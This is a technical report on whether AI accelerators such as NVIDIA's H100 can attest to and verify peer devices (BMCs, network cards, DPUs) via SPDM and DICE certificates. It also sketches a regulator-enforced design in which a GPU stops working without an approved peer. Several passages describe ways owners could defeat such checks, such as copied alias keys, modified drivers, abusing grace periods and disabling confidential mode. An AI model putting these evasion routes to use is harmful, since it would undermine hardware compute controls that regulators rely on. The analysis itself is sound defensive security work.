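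To verify a BMC from its certificates, the GPU would check the chain and challenge the BMC as usual, and also compare the firmware hashes in the chain with its reference values. If these checks pass, the GPU has confirmed that the BMC is genuine and which firmware it booted, without requesting measurements.

The GPU has to check every hash in the chain, because each layer certifies the hash of the next. A malicious boot loader could load unapproved main firmware and sign a certificate that lists an approved hash for it. But it could not falsify its own hash, which DICE had already put in the certificate for the boot key.

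An owner who exploits a flaw in running, approved BMC firmware may be able to copy the alias private key and use it on another device, along with a certificate that contains an approved hash. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a leaked CDI allows this kind of impersonation. Rejecting that firmware version would make the stolen key useless, but it would also mean rejecting every uncompromised BMC that had not yet updated.

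### NVIDIA's network cards and DPUs

BlueField-3, the DPU in the DGX B300, already produces certificates of this kind. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six:

- L1 to L3 are part of the firmware image.
- NVIDIA installs L4 during production, in write-protected memory.
- The device generates L5 and L6 at each boot and keeps them in volatile memory, so they disappear when it loses power.

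L5 contains a SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware. L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and its private key signs the device's SPDM measurements. In the terms used above, L4 probably certifies the device key, L5 the boot key and L6 the alias key. A GPU could get the whole chain from slot 0 with GET_CERTIFICATE. It should verify the chain against its own stored copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, since an owner might load an image with a different one.

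BlueField-3 also has slots for customers' certificate chains, and a regulator could use one to mark a device as approved.

The network cards follow the same pattern. NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates* describes one more level, while *ConnectX-8 Certificates* and *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describe the same six levels as BlueField-3.

| Device | Installed in production | Generated at boot | Firmware hashes in the chain | Label of the hash field |
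|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueField-3 | L4 | L5–L6 | 2 | 2.23.133.5.4.1 |
| ConnectX-7 | L4 | L5–L7 | 3 | 2.23.133.5.4.1 |
| ConnectX-8 | L4 | L5–L6 | 2 | 2.23.133.5.4.1 |
| ConnectX-9 | L4 | L5–L6 | 2 | 2.23.133.5.4.1.1 |

The labels differ because the three older devices follow the Trusted Computing Group's *Implicit Identity Based Device Attestation* (2018). NVIDIA acknowledges that the registry now reserves the older devices' label for a different structure, called TCBINFO. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, uses the label in the newer way in its source file *dice tcb.rs*. A GPU that followed only the current standard might fail to read a BlueField-3 certificate, so its designers would need to support both formats. The format could change again, because the Trusted Computing Group released a new draft of its attestation architecture for public review in July 2026.

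These devices can supply evidence but support few other SPDM features. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists three capabilities: CERT_CAP for certificates, CHAL_CAP for challenges, and MEAS_CAP with a value of 2, which means the device can sign its measurements. The only algorithms are SHA-384 for hashes and ECDSA P-384 for signatures. NVIDIA lists no flag for key exchange, mutual authentication or fresh measurements, so a GPU could not rely on any of them.

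The missing session features may already exist in some form. DMTF has separate specifications for protected messages inside SPDM sessions, and NVIDIA offers support for two of them on request (*Secure Messages using SPDM*, 2025). A large customer or a government might therefore be able to get sessions on at least some of these devices without new hardware. NVIDIA does not specify which devices the offer covers or whether it includes mutual authentication.

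NVIDIA added SPDM features to ConnectX-7 gradually. The first firmware with attestation could return certificates, but CHALLENGE and GET_MEASUREMENTS did not yet work, according to NVIDIA release notes. Both are on the later list of supported commands. The early version worked only on secure cards with production certificates installed. A card that left the factory without a certified key cannot prove its identity, even if a firmware update adds the commands.

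In March 2026, NVIDIA still listed SPDM 1.1 for its newer ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards and the NVLink 6 switch chip, though DMTF had released three later versions by May 2025. BlueField-4 is missing from that list and from the more recent device list in NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*. NVIDIA may document it later, but for now BlueField-3 is the DPU with a published certificate chain.

### What a BMC can prove about itself

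The BMC is the natural peer for a GPU, but it usually collects evidence about other devices. For example, *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023) proposes a background program for OpenBMC, an open-source operating system for BMCs. The program would find every device in the server that supports SPDM, connect to each one and fetch its certificates. It would then wait for an administrator to request signed measurements.

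Sun's design does not give the BMC its own attestation key. OpenBMC manages some certificates that identify the BMC, for purposes such as secure web connections, but users can install and replace them. An administrator can use these certificates to check that they have reached the right server, but a GPU that must treat the administrator as a possible attacker cannot rely on them.

NVIDIA gives some BMCs an identity by adding a separate chip, called an external root of trust (eRoT). NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes this arrangement in a switch tray of the GB200 NVL, a system that fills a rack. The eRoT measures its own firmware and the contents of the two flash memory chips that hold the BMC's firmware, then signs the measurements with a key that only it can access. The BMC, as the requester, collects the signed measurements from the eRoT and passes them to an outside verifier.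 The BMC cannot alter them without invalidating the signature.

A GPU could send its own nonce to the eRoT, directly or through the BMC, and check that signature. The check would show that a genuine eRoT was present and that the flash memory beside it contained approved firmware, but not that the processor sending the GPU commands was running that firmware. An owner might leave the eRoT and its flash memory in place and wire the GPU's management connection to a different controller.

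An SPDM session would not solve this problem, because the eRoT would hold the session keys. The eRoT could instead derive an alias key from the hash of the BMC's firmware and pass that key to the BMC at boot. The GPU could then open a session with the BMC itself. But an owner could try to intercept the key as it crosses the circuit board between the two chips. A root of trust inside the BMC chip would keep the key off the board, but would require a different chip.

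The eRoT is also less flexible than the network cards. All its certificates lead to an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out certificates from anyone else. A regulator could not put its own certificate on an eRoT, so the GPU would have to trust NVIDIA's root and get the regulator's approval some other way. NVIDIA also puts eRoTs beside CPUs and switch chips, so the GPU would have to check that a certificate belonged to a BMC's eRoT.

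A DPU needs two checks because it has its own BMC. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists an internal root of trust for the DPU's Arm processors and network hardware, and an eRoT for its BMC. If a GPU checked only the internal root of trust, an owner could load unapproved firmware on the DPU's BMC without failing the check. The Redfish interface supports only slot 0, so a verifier that uses it cannot request a customer's certificate chain. A GPU would have to query the DPU directly over SPDM to use a regulator's certificate in another slot.

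Open Compute Project standards do not fill these gaps, because they are designed around the server checking its components. In Palmer's model, a verifier in the main processor, the BMC or a dedicated device checks "attesters" such as network cards and storage drives. The server must have a root of trust, but an attester is not responsible for verifying other attesters. A GPU in this model responds to attestation requests from the BMC but does not have to send any.

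Palmer's requirements would still make network cards and DPUs better peers. They include SPDM 1.2 or later, fresh measurements, and commands for installing certificates and splitting long messages. They also make signed answers to challenges compulsory, though these are optional in SPDM. The capabilities NVIDIA lists for its cards don't meet the requirements for the SPDM version or fresh measurements. Palmer's list of required capabilities also omits mutual authentication and key exchange, so even a fully compliant card might not support route A.

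Palmer also gives the device's owner a key that authorizes changes to its critical settings. That makes sense when the owner is protecting the server from outsiders, but in a peer check, the owner could use the same key to weaken the peer. DICE helps if it measures the changed settings, because the GPU would then receive a different hash. Palmer requires devices to use hardware alone to reveal settings that could compromise their security, such as an enabled debugging port.

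OpenPRoT's *Attestation* describes firmware, now in development, that lets a root-of-trust chip act as both requester and responder and judge other devices' answers locally. A server maker could use such a chip as a more capable peer, or to vouch for a BMC. OpenPRoT leaves the secret, the key derivation and the certificate chain to the hardware manufacturer, so the firmware cannot give an identity to a chip that lacks one.

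### What a GPU would need to judge a peer

OpenPRoT's local verifier is a useful guide to what the GPU would need, because it is designed to work without an internet connection. The verifier needs trusted root certificates, a signed list of reference values, and rules for what to accept. The GPU would also need a way to find out that a certificate was no longer valid.

The GPU could store just a 48-byte SHA-384 hash of each accepted root certificate as a trust anchor and get the full certificate from the peer. One NVIDIA root might cover NVIDIA's network cards, DPUs and eRoTs, but the GPU would need more anchors for BMCs with another company's root of trust. The peer would have to store its complete certificate chain. Google allows some manufacturers to wait until a verifier asks before certifying device keys online, which would not suit a GPU in an isolated data centre.

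Reference values take more space and change more often. If a regulator approved 50 firmware releases for each of four types of peer, with two hashes per release, the GPU would have to store 400 hashes, or about 19 kilobytes. That is little data, but the GPU would need a new list whenever a peer received a security patch.

The GPU could store only a public key and fetch the list from outside. NVIDIA already publishes signed lists for its devices in the CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) format. The host or even the untrusted peer could deliver such a list, since neither could change it without invalidating the signature. But they could deliver an old one, so the GPU would have to record the newest list it had received and reject anything older. That record would need storage that the owner cannot reset.

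NVIDIA's published lists of reference values may not be enough for a check that relies only on certificates. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* describes lists for the measurements that a device returns over SPDM. For ConnectX-7, NVIDIA provides a list of the hashes inside the certificates only on request. In an earlier edition of *BlueField-3 Certificates*, NVIDIA promised to provide BlueField-3 lists through an online service from April 2025. A GPU designer would have to obtain the certificate hashes from NVIDIA or have the GPU request the SPDM measurements as well as the certificates.

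NVIDIA vouches for its devices' identities and supplies the reference values. A regulator that wanted to approve some NVIDIA firmware and reject the rest would need its own signed list, and the GPU would have to give that list priority.

The regulator could avoid lists of hashes by certifying a key that depends on the firmware. The Open Compute Project draft lets an organisation choose which of a device's keys to certify. If it chooses one derived from approved firmware, a change to that firmware produces a different key and the certificate stops working. The GPU would then need only the regulator's root certificate, but the regulator would have to issue a new certificate to every peer after each update. SPDM's current command for requesting a certificate does not prove which device sent the request, so the draft adds a command in which the device also signs the request with an already certified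 key.

Such a certificate works again if the owner reinstalls the old firmware, because the old inputs recreate the old key. The Open Compute Project therefore recommends a separate way to withdraw certificates permanently, such as a certificate revocation list, which is a signed list of certificates that a verifier should reject. Revocation is also needed when a peer's device key leaks, because a firmware update does not change that key and certificates in slot 0 can remain valid for longer than the device is in use.

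An owner has a reason to withhold a revocation list that names their own BMC, so the GPU would have to require a recent list. To check the list's age, it would need a secure clock or a fresh statement from the regulator. A regulator that already issued expiring licences could put the latest list's version number in each licence, and the GPU would accept a new licence only with that list. The list could become large. Certificate serial numbers can take up to 20 bytes, so a list of 10,000 revoked peers could take about 200 kilobytes.

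Revoking one BMC would also affect all the GPUs that depend on it. In a DGX B300, eight GPUs would slow down or stop until someone fitted an approved replacement. If an attacker stole the key of an intermediate certificate authority, the regulator might have to revoke every peer certified under it, including those in data centres that had followed the rules.

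## What current GPUs can attest and verify

No AI chip on sale is known to check a BMC, network card or DPU before it runs. NVIDIA's H100, the chip with the most public evidence, can prove its identity and which firmware it is running. NVIDIA's driver, the software on the server's CPU that operates the GPU, also contains code for authenticating itself to the GPU, but that code does not involve the BMC.

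The evidence is partly indirect because NVIDIA keeps most of the GPU's firmware secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied H100s in an eight-GPU server. They added logging to the open parts of the driver, intercepted library calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They could not observe the processors inside the GPU, so they inferred what the processors do from the messages going in and out. NVIDIA's source code and answers on its developer forum fill some of the gaps.

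### How an H100 starts

An H100 starts in stages, and each stage checks the next one's firmware before running it. An NVIDIA engineer described the order in a 2024 forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The chain begins with an external root of trust (eRoT), if the board has one, and continues through three small processors inside the GPU chip: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2).

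| Component | Location | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| eRoT | Separate chip on the GPU board | The FSP's firmware |
| FSP | GPU | Its own firmware, then the GSP's first-stage firmware |
| GSP | GPU | Its main firmware, then probably SEC2's firmware |
| SEC2 | GPU | Signed commands and encrypted data from the CPU in confidential mode |

The eRoT starts first and controls the board's flash memory. It checks the FSP's firmware, which the FSP's unchangeable boot code then checks again. The eRoT also answers SPDM requests about itself and the contents of the flash memory, over a channel that bypasses the driver. A BMC can therefore check the firmware stored on a GPU board without querying the GPU's processors. The GPU does not seem to depend on the eRoT as a peer, since the chain also works on boards without one.

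The FSP starts running as soon as the GPU has power, according to the Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. When the FSP is ready, the driver sends it a message with the memory address of the GSP's first-stage firmware, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3072 public key and a signature. The FSP verifies the signature and starts the first-stage firmware, which checks and loads the GSP's main firmware.

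Since the driver supplies the public key, the FSP must also be able to confirm that the key belongs to NVIDIA. Otherwise, owners could sign their own firmware. In the forum thread *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, the user mark-cooper asked about custom firmware and was told that NVIDIA must write everything that runs on the GPU.

The driver package includes both stages of the GSP's firmware, so NVIDIA can change what the GSP does by releasing a new driver. An owner who dislikes the change might try to keep using an old signed release. For users of confidential computing features, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrades from version 1.8.0 or later of the Hopper server firmware to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". This could mean that the hardware blocks the old versions or only that NVIDIA will not help customers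 who install them.

SEC2's role is less clear. The NVIDIA engineer puts it last in the chain, after the GSP. Linux kernel documentation also gives SEC2 no role in starting the GSP on Hopper or its successor, Blackwell, although it came first in the chain on the older Ampere chips. But Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. Blackwell chips may differ in how they start the GSP.

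### Which processor holds the identity key

The sources agree that each H100 has a permanent identity key in its fuses, but not on which processor uses it. Gu and colleagues interpret NVIDIA's patents to mean that only SEC2 can read the key and that SEC2 generates the attestation report. A 2023 NVIDIA talk assigns attestation to the FSP. The NVIDIA engineer on the forum said that one part of the GSP's firmware handles SPDM messages and another part signs them.

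The GSP is probably the signer on the H100, because the GPU's identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot code. The patents are a poor guide to any one chip because they are written to cover many possible designs. SEC2 or the FSP might still use the fused key first during start-up and pass the GSP a key derived from it.

The disagreement makes no difference to a customer who wants to protect data, because all three processors are inside the part of the GPU that the customer has to trust. It matters more to someone designing a peer check, because NVIDIA can replace the GSP's firmware with a driver update but cannot change boot code built into the chip.

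The GPU signs reports with an attestation key that is separate from its identity key. It derives the attestation key by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, much as a DICE device derives its alias key. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

### Attestation as NVIDIA ships it

In the attestation process that NVIDIA offers for the H100, the GPU is the SPDM responder and the driver is the requester. A separate program, the verifier, judges the result. It normally runs in the customer's virtual machine, which the CPU protects from the cloud provider. The process has five steps:

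1. The verifier generates a nonce and asks the driver for a report.
2. The driver asks the GSP for signed measurements and returns them to the verifier.
3. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and identity certificates, and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
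4. It asks an NVIDIA online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
5. It uses the attestation certificate to check the report's signature, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for the firmware versions named in the report, and compares them with the report's 64 measurement records.

The verifier can express its result as a list of separate claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes one for whether the firmware identity in the certificate matches the report, and others for whether the signatures on the reference values are valid. A customer can then decide which failures to tolerate, without involving the GPU.

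NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs with the operating system's highest privileges, even though the report includes measurements labelled "driver". In another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user had compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver, and the GPU still passed attestation. According to the reply, the GPU measures its fuses, the firmware in its flash memory and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. Customers who want to verify the kernel driver have to use the CPU's attestation.

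The experiment matters for a peer check because it shows that an H100 can work normally under software its owner has altered. The owner could likewise alter any rule that the driver enforces.

Attestation is also tied to confidential computing. According to the reply to mark-cooper, who wanted to detect swapped GPUs without interrupting their work, the H100's hardware could in principle sign a message with its private key outside confidential computing mode. The ordinary software does not seem to offer this. The answer in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* was that Ampere had SPDM only as a proof of concept, so Hopper was effectively the only generation with usable attestation at the time.

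### The ready state

After starting in confidential mode, an H100 accepts a customer's work only once software has set it to a "ready" state. Usually, the verifier checks the attestation report first, and the user can then choose to mark the GPU as ready.

This is the closest existing feature to a GPU that does no computing until a check succeeds, but the check and the release both happen outside the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe the release as the user's choice, so the GPU does not seem to require proof of a verifier's approval. An owner could therefore start the GPU without that approval.

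Public descriptions do not establish whether the driver or the GPU enforces the wait. If the driver does, an owner could remove the wait by changing a few lines of code, and the GPU would still produce a valid attestation report. If the GSP's firmware does, the owner would need new firmware signed by NVIDIA to remove the wait, but could still send the ordinary release command.

The H100 does enforce other restrictions itself. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks most of the host's attempts to read the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations through which software operates the chip. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error code. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations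 still returned a nonzero value. The researchers could not tell what most of these were for.

The firewall shows that an H100 can limit what its host does regardless of which driver the host runs. But the owner can turn the firewall off by leaving confidential mode. The mode setting is in memory attached to the GPU, and an administrator can change it with a tool on the server or through the BMC. The change takes effect at the next reset. Linux kernel documentation lists the setting among the "knobs" that the FSP exposes, alongside those for memory error correction and the links between GPUs. A regulator who relied on confidential mode would need to prevent the owner from changing this setting.

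### Mutual authentication in NVIDIA's driver

NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a driver source file with copyright dates from 2022 to 2024, has a compile-time option for mutual authentication, which goes beyond NVIDIA's descriptions of attestation. In this code, the driver takes the role of the peer in route A, which opens the session and must prove its identity to the GPU. With the option on, the driver declares support for the features that role would need: key exchange, encapsulated requests, mutual authentication, protected messages and heartbeats.

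The driver loads its own certificate chain into slot 0 and offers to sign with RSA-3072, while the GPU signs with ECDSA P-384. If the driver cannot find its certificates, it stops setting up SPDM and reports an error. With the option off, the driver loads no certificates of its own and drops the flags for mutual authentication and encapsulated requests, but it can still open an encrypted session.

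Shipped drivers probably have mutual authentication enabled. The build settings that NVIDIA published with the code include the comment "Enable mutual authentication and encapsulated process both". The same settings turn on RSA-3072 and turn off the other RSA variants. The GPU's own SPDM signatures do not use RSA, so the driver would have little reason to include it except to produce its own signatures. NVIDIA builds its open and proprietary kernel drivers from the same source, so both likely behave this way, though the company could compile its own packages with different settings.

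NVIDIA publishes new source code with every driver release, so later versions may differ from the 2024 code. The option's presence shows only what the driver can do. The GPU's half of the exchange is in closed firmware, which determines whether the driver must authenticate and would contain any check of the driver's certificates against a trust anchor. NVIDIA has not documented whether the GPU makes this check or accepts any well-formed certificate chain.

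The driver's function for checking the GPU's certificates always returns "true", and a comment explains that the separate verifier is responsible for the real check. The driver therefore opens an encrypted session before the device at the other end has been verified as a genuine GPU. It also sets its limit on the GPU's response time to the maximum, with a comment that it will not check the timing, so it would accept a slow answer from a relay.

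#### Where the driver's private key might be

To authenticate itself, the driver needs a private key that matches its certificate. The source file does not show where that key is stored. It might be in the driver package, or the driver might obtain it from secure hardware on the server.

The first seems more likely. The same driver has to work on servers with AMD and Intel processors, and its set-up code requests a certificate chain that depends on the type of GPU, but never requests an identity from the server. If the private key ships with the driver, every customer with that version probably has the same key.

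Such a key would be very weak proof of identity, because anyone could download the driver, extract the key and use it in other software. Using the key would show that the requester had a copy of it, but not which server the requester was in, who controlled that server or whether someone had modified the driver. The forum user's altered driver is consistent with this, since it evidently opened a session with the GPU, but the user may have built it with the option on or off.

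A key in the CPU's secure hardware would be harder to copy, but it would identify the CPU side of the server, so the GPU still could not use it to authenticate the BMC. The driver is also a bad choice of peer, however well it protects its key, because it runs under the owner's control on the machine that a peer check is supposed to restrict.

The code is still evidence of what the GPU's firmware might already contain. If NVIDIA enables the option by default because the H100 requires it, the GSP must be able to send encapsulated requests, receive another device's certificates and verify its signature. In principle, a BMC could then take the driver's place in the exchange, but its certificates would need to lead to a trust anchor that the GPU enforces, and each BMC would need its own key. ConnectX cards and BlueField DPUs could not do this as easily, because NVIDIA lists no key-exchange command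 for them and they sign with ECDSA P-384, while the driver's code uses RSA-3072.

### A session the GPU can do without

In confidential mode, the H100 depends on SPDM. The driver opens an SPDM session before the GSP's main firmware starts. According to the forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, the session supplies the keys that encrypt every later start-up command from the CPU, so the GPU cannot finish starting without it.

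If the GPU also requires mutual authentication, the H100 already has a limited peer check, in which the peer is the driver. But an owner can avoid this check by using ordinary mode. Linux kernel documentation describes how Nova, an open-source driver in development, starts Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Nova waits for the FSP, sends it the message about the GSP's firmware and receives a reply. This sequence does not include an SPDM session. *drm/nouveau*, a set of changes by Skeggs and Tabi to an older open-source driver, also added support for the H100 without confidential computing.

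Drivers that don't use the normal driver's code path are the best evidence that an H100 does not require an approved peer. They can start the GPU without a certificate or private key. They still need NVIDIA's signed firmware, but it will run for anyone who loads it correctly.

### What happens when heartbeats stop

The driver supports heartbeats whether or not mutual authentication is on. If the GPU sets a heartbeat period that differs from the driver's fixed default, the driver reports an error and treats the session as failed. When the driver shuts down normally, it stops the heartbeats and closes the GPU's side of the session.

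An unexpected stop is harder to assess because NVIDIA has not documented what the GPU's firmware does in that case. Under SPDM's rules, the GPU should end the session after two periods without session traffic, but whether it also stops the work in progress depends on the firmware.

The keys that protect the work might outlast the SPDM session. The driver can extract a master secret from the open session, and does so only once. Gu and colleagues count 44 keys that the driver and GPU derive from this secret: 6 for the GSP, 6 for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. SPDM uses separate keys for its own messages. The GPU could erase the 44 keys when the heartbeats stop, but closing the SPDM session does not by itself require that.

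Even a strict response to missed heartbeats would add little when the peer is the driver, because the driver prepares and manages the GPU's jobs, and without it the GPU soon runs out of work anyway. Heartbeats would be more useful with a BMC, since the GPU could otherwise keep computing after an owner disconnected the BMC. The existing code shows that NVIDIA has already built the basic mechanism, at least on the driver's side.

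The driver's settings also limit it to one SPDM session at a time. If the GPU's firmware has the same limit, a BMC could not keep its own session open while the driver used confidential mode. The GPU would need to support a second session or have a separate SPDM responder for the BMC.

### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Blackwell extends confidential computing but, as far as the documents show, does not change which component checks which. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list confidential mode on the Blackwell B200 as generally available for a virtual machine with one GPU. Encrypted data still passes between the CPU and the GPU through a shared area of memory. In this mode, NVIDIA does not yet support key rotation, which replaces the keys while the GPU is running.

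Blackwell was also due to encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Gu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that two GPUs would need shared keys to exchange data safely, because neither can access the other's protected memory. This would be the closest NVIDIA's design comes to having a GPU communicate securely with another device in the server. But software that has checked both GPUs can supply the keys, so sharing a key does not show that either GPU checks the other. NVLink encryption would also not involve the BMC.

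A third expected change, Trusted I/O, would let a GPU read and write a virtual machine's protected memory directly, once the CPU has verified the GPU. In Intel's and AMD's versions, a security manager on the CPU side contacts its counterpart in the GPU over SPDM and checks the GPU's identity and measurements. The virtual machine then makes the final decision on access. The GPU would still gain access by passing a check, as it does now, and Gu and colleagues describe no step in which it verifies the CPU.

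Blackwell makes NVIDIA's side of the exchange easier to study. NVIDIA supports Blackwell and later chips only with its open kernel driver, so outsiders can read the code that starts them and see whether it authenticates itself. The GPU's firmware remains closed.

The public evidence on Vera Rubin, the next generation, is mostly about the equipment around the GPUs. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists certificate authorities for the identity of a "VR NVL" switch tray, apparently part of a Vera Rubin rack.

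The identities described so far each cover one chip, whereas a tray certificate covers a whole tray and could eventually help a GPU identify the system it belongs to. But the certificate authorities cover switch trays, which are separate from the trays that hold the GPUs, and NVIDIA's list does not include GPUs checking these certificates. In current NVIDIA systems, management software checks them.

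### Absent or undocumented

Nearly all the detailed evidence is about NVIDIA. AMD, Intel and Google also make AI accelerators, but none of their accelerators is known to verify a BMC, network card or DPU. This is weak evidence that they do not, because a company could include such a check without announcing it. Google could do so particularly easily, since it designs both its chips and their servers. Intel's and AMD's Trusted I/O documents do not settle the question, since they describe how a CPU decides whether to trust a device.

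Academic prototypes, too, mostly have the GPU attest to a verifier. SAGE, which Gu and colleagues review, used a protected area of an Intel CPU as a local verifier for a GPU. Researchers could modify the hardware of less common accelerators, but they again aimed to protect a customer's data.

For NVIDIA's chips, it is possible to be more specific about which features are missing and which are merely undocumented.

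| Question | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does an H100 need an SPDM session to start in ordinary mode? | Open-source drivers start it without one | Documented as absent |
| Does attestation check the kernel driver? | A forum reply rules it out, and a modified driver passed | Documented as absent |
| Can NVIDIA's network cards open SPDM sessions as standard? | The list of supported commands has no key exchange | Absent from the list |
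| Does an H100 verify its driver's certificates? | The driver can supply them, but the GPU's firmware is closed | Not documented |
| Does an H100 stop work when heartbeats stop? | The driver supports heartbeats, but the GPU's response is unknown | Not documented |
| Does any NVIDIA GPU verify a BMC, network card or DPU? | No such step in the published start-up or attestation process | Not documented |

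NVIDIA's GPUs probably don't verify the BMC, and the evidence for this goes beyond a lack of documentation. In its threat model for confidential computing, NVIDIA assumes that an attacker may control the BMC, and the GPU doesn't wait for a BMC at any point during start-up. If a check were compulsory, owners would notice that a GPU stopped working after they replaced a BMC, and open-source driver developers would have run into the requirement.

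The GSP's closed firmware might already have an optional or dormant feature for sending SPDM requests over the board's management connection, or for accepting a BMC's certificate in place of the driver's. Nobody outside NVIDIA could easily tell, because the GPU would behave normally until someone turned the feature on.

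## How a GPU could refuse to run without an accepted peer

Many of the parts needed for a peer check exist, but no published design specifies one in full. SPDM provides the messages, NVIDIA's confidential mode has a restricted state, and proposals for licensing AI chips describe how a chip could count its own work and stop. The design below combines these parts. Steps without a named source are inferences from how the published parts work, and nobody appears to have built or tested the full design.

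### One check from power-on to renewal

Suppose each GPU in a DGX B300 requires an approved BMC and uses route B, in which the GPU is the requester. The check could run as follows:

1. The GPU starts in a restricted state, in which it can do little more than run the check.
2. It generates a fresh nonce.
3. It fetches the BMC's certificate chain and sends the nonce with a request for signed measurements.
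4. It compares the answers with its stored policy, which contains the trust anchor, the approved firmware and any revoked certificates.
5. It opens an SPDM session and confirms that the BMC that signed the measurements also signed the key exchange.
6. It lifts the restriction.
7. It expects a heartbeat every 30 seconds and requests new measurements every hour.
8. If either fails, it keeps working for a grace period and then returns to the restricted state.

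Licensing designs start a chip in much the same way. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes firmware that blocks computation until the chip receives a valid licence. NVIDIA's ready state works similarly, and Google Cloud tells customers to set it again after each reboot. But according to NVIDIA's guide to its attestation software, the command that sets the ready state is separate from attestation, so the owner could send it without completing a peer check. To prevent this, the processor that verified the BMC would have to lift the restriction itself.

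A restricted GPU must still accept signed firmware and policy updates. Otherwise, an administrator who patched the BMC before updating the GPU's list of approved firmware could lock the GPU permanently, because the GPU would reject both the BMC's new firmware and the updated list.

The designers would have to choose between stopping a restricted GPU and slowing it down. A slowdown does less harm to honest owners when a check fails by mistake, but an owner with many GPUs might accept it, because 100,000 restricted GPUs running at 5% of full speed would still do the work of 5,000.

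The nonce prevents replay only if it never repeats. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a later design by Petrie, uses 128-bit nonces and estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, a new nonce would have about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching an old one. SPDM's nonces are twice as long. An attacker would do better to interfere with the random number generator, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

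Nonces also save storage. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip must permanently record which licences it has used, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits for this. A GPU that sends a new nonce each time doesn't need a record of old answers.

The GPU's owner must not be able to change the policy. Petrie's design stores the regulator's public key in the chip's firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes. The trust anchor and time limits for a peer check could be stored there too, but the manufacturer could then weaken the check with any new firmware release. Petrie suggests that licences could require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. A GPU could apply the same rule to policy changes.

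If the GPU used route A instead, a single key exchange with mutual authentication would replace steps 3 to 5, and the GPU would have to rely on the BMC's certificates for evidence of the BMC's firmware.

#### Renewal and the grace period

Repeated attestation is already practical. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of rented machines in which each protected virtual machine re-attests about every 72 minutes. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* recommends occasionally re-attesting a GPU while it is running.

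The GPU also needs to measure the interval, which it could do by counting clock cycles, as Petrie proposes for licences. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 5.8 days at 2 gigahertz. An hour at that speed is 7.2 trillion cycles. An owner could stretch the hour by slowing the clock, but that would not let the GPU do more work before the next check.

A grace period lets the GPU keep working through an ordinary BMC reset. If the grace period is 30 minutes and heartbeats are 30 seconds apart, the GPU would detect a missing BMC after a minute and could run without it for 31 minutes in total. With hourly renewals and no heartbeats, it could run for up to 90 minutes.

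An owner could abuse the grace period by reconnecting the BMC just long enough to pass each check. If a check took ten seconds and the GPU could then run alone for 31 minutes, one genuine BMC could serve more than 180 GPUs in turn. The GPU should therefore limit how many grace periods it allows, and store the count where a power cycle cannot reset it. If it had 100 spare fuse bits and used one for each grace period, it could allow 20 a year for five years.

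The BMC's approved firmware could also refuse to serve more than eight different GPUs in a day. The BMC would then have to identify each GPU, which in route B requires mutual authentication. Replacing a broken GPU would need an exception.

### Where the check could sit

A peer check is only as effective as the restriction the GPU applies when the check fails. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chip could throttle one capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them.

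Refusing to boot blocks every job, but the GPU can do this only at startup. Lowering the clock speed slows every job. Limiting memory transfers would also affect almost any AI job, because model weights and training data pass through memory. Disabling NVLink would mainly affect jobs that use several GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could still send the data over PCIe through the CPU, though more slowly. They suggest adding delay to PCIe to make this less attractive.

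| Location | What it could withhold | Who could remove the check |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | New jobs | The owner, by editing or replacing the driver |
| GSP firmware | Memory and new jobs, probably also clock speed and NVLink | NVIDIA, or an owner who can install an older signed release |
| FSP | Boot | NVIDIA, if the check is in updatable firmware |
| eRoT | Boot | An owner who can remove or bypass a chip on the board |
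| Blocks across the chip | Computation itself | Only an attacker who can disable most of the blocks |

A check in the driver would be the easiest to add but the least reliable, because owners can modify the driver or use an open-source alternative.

#### The GPU System Processor

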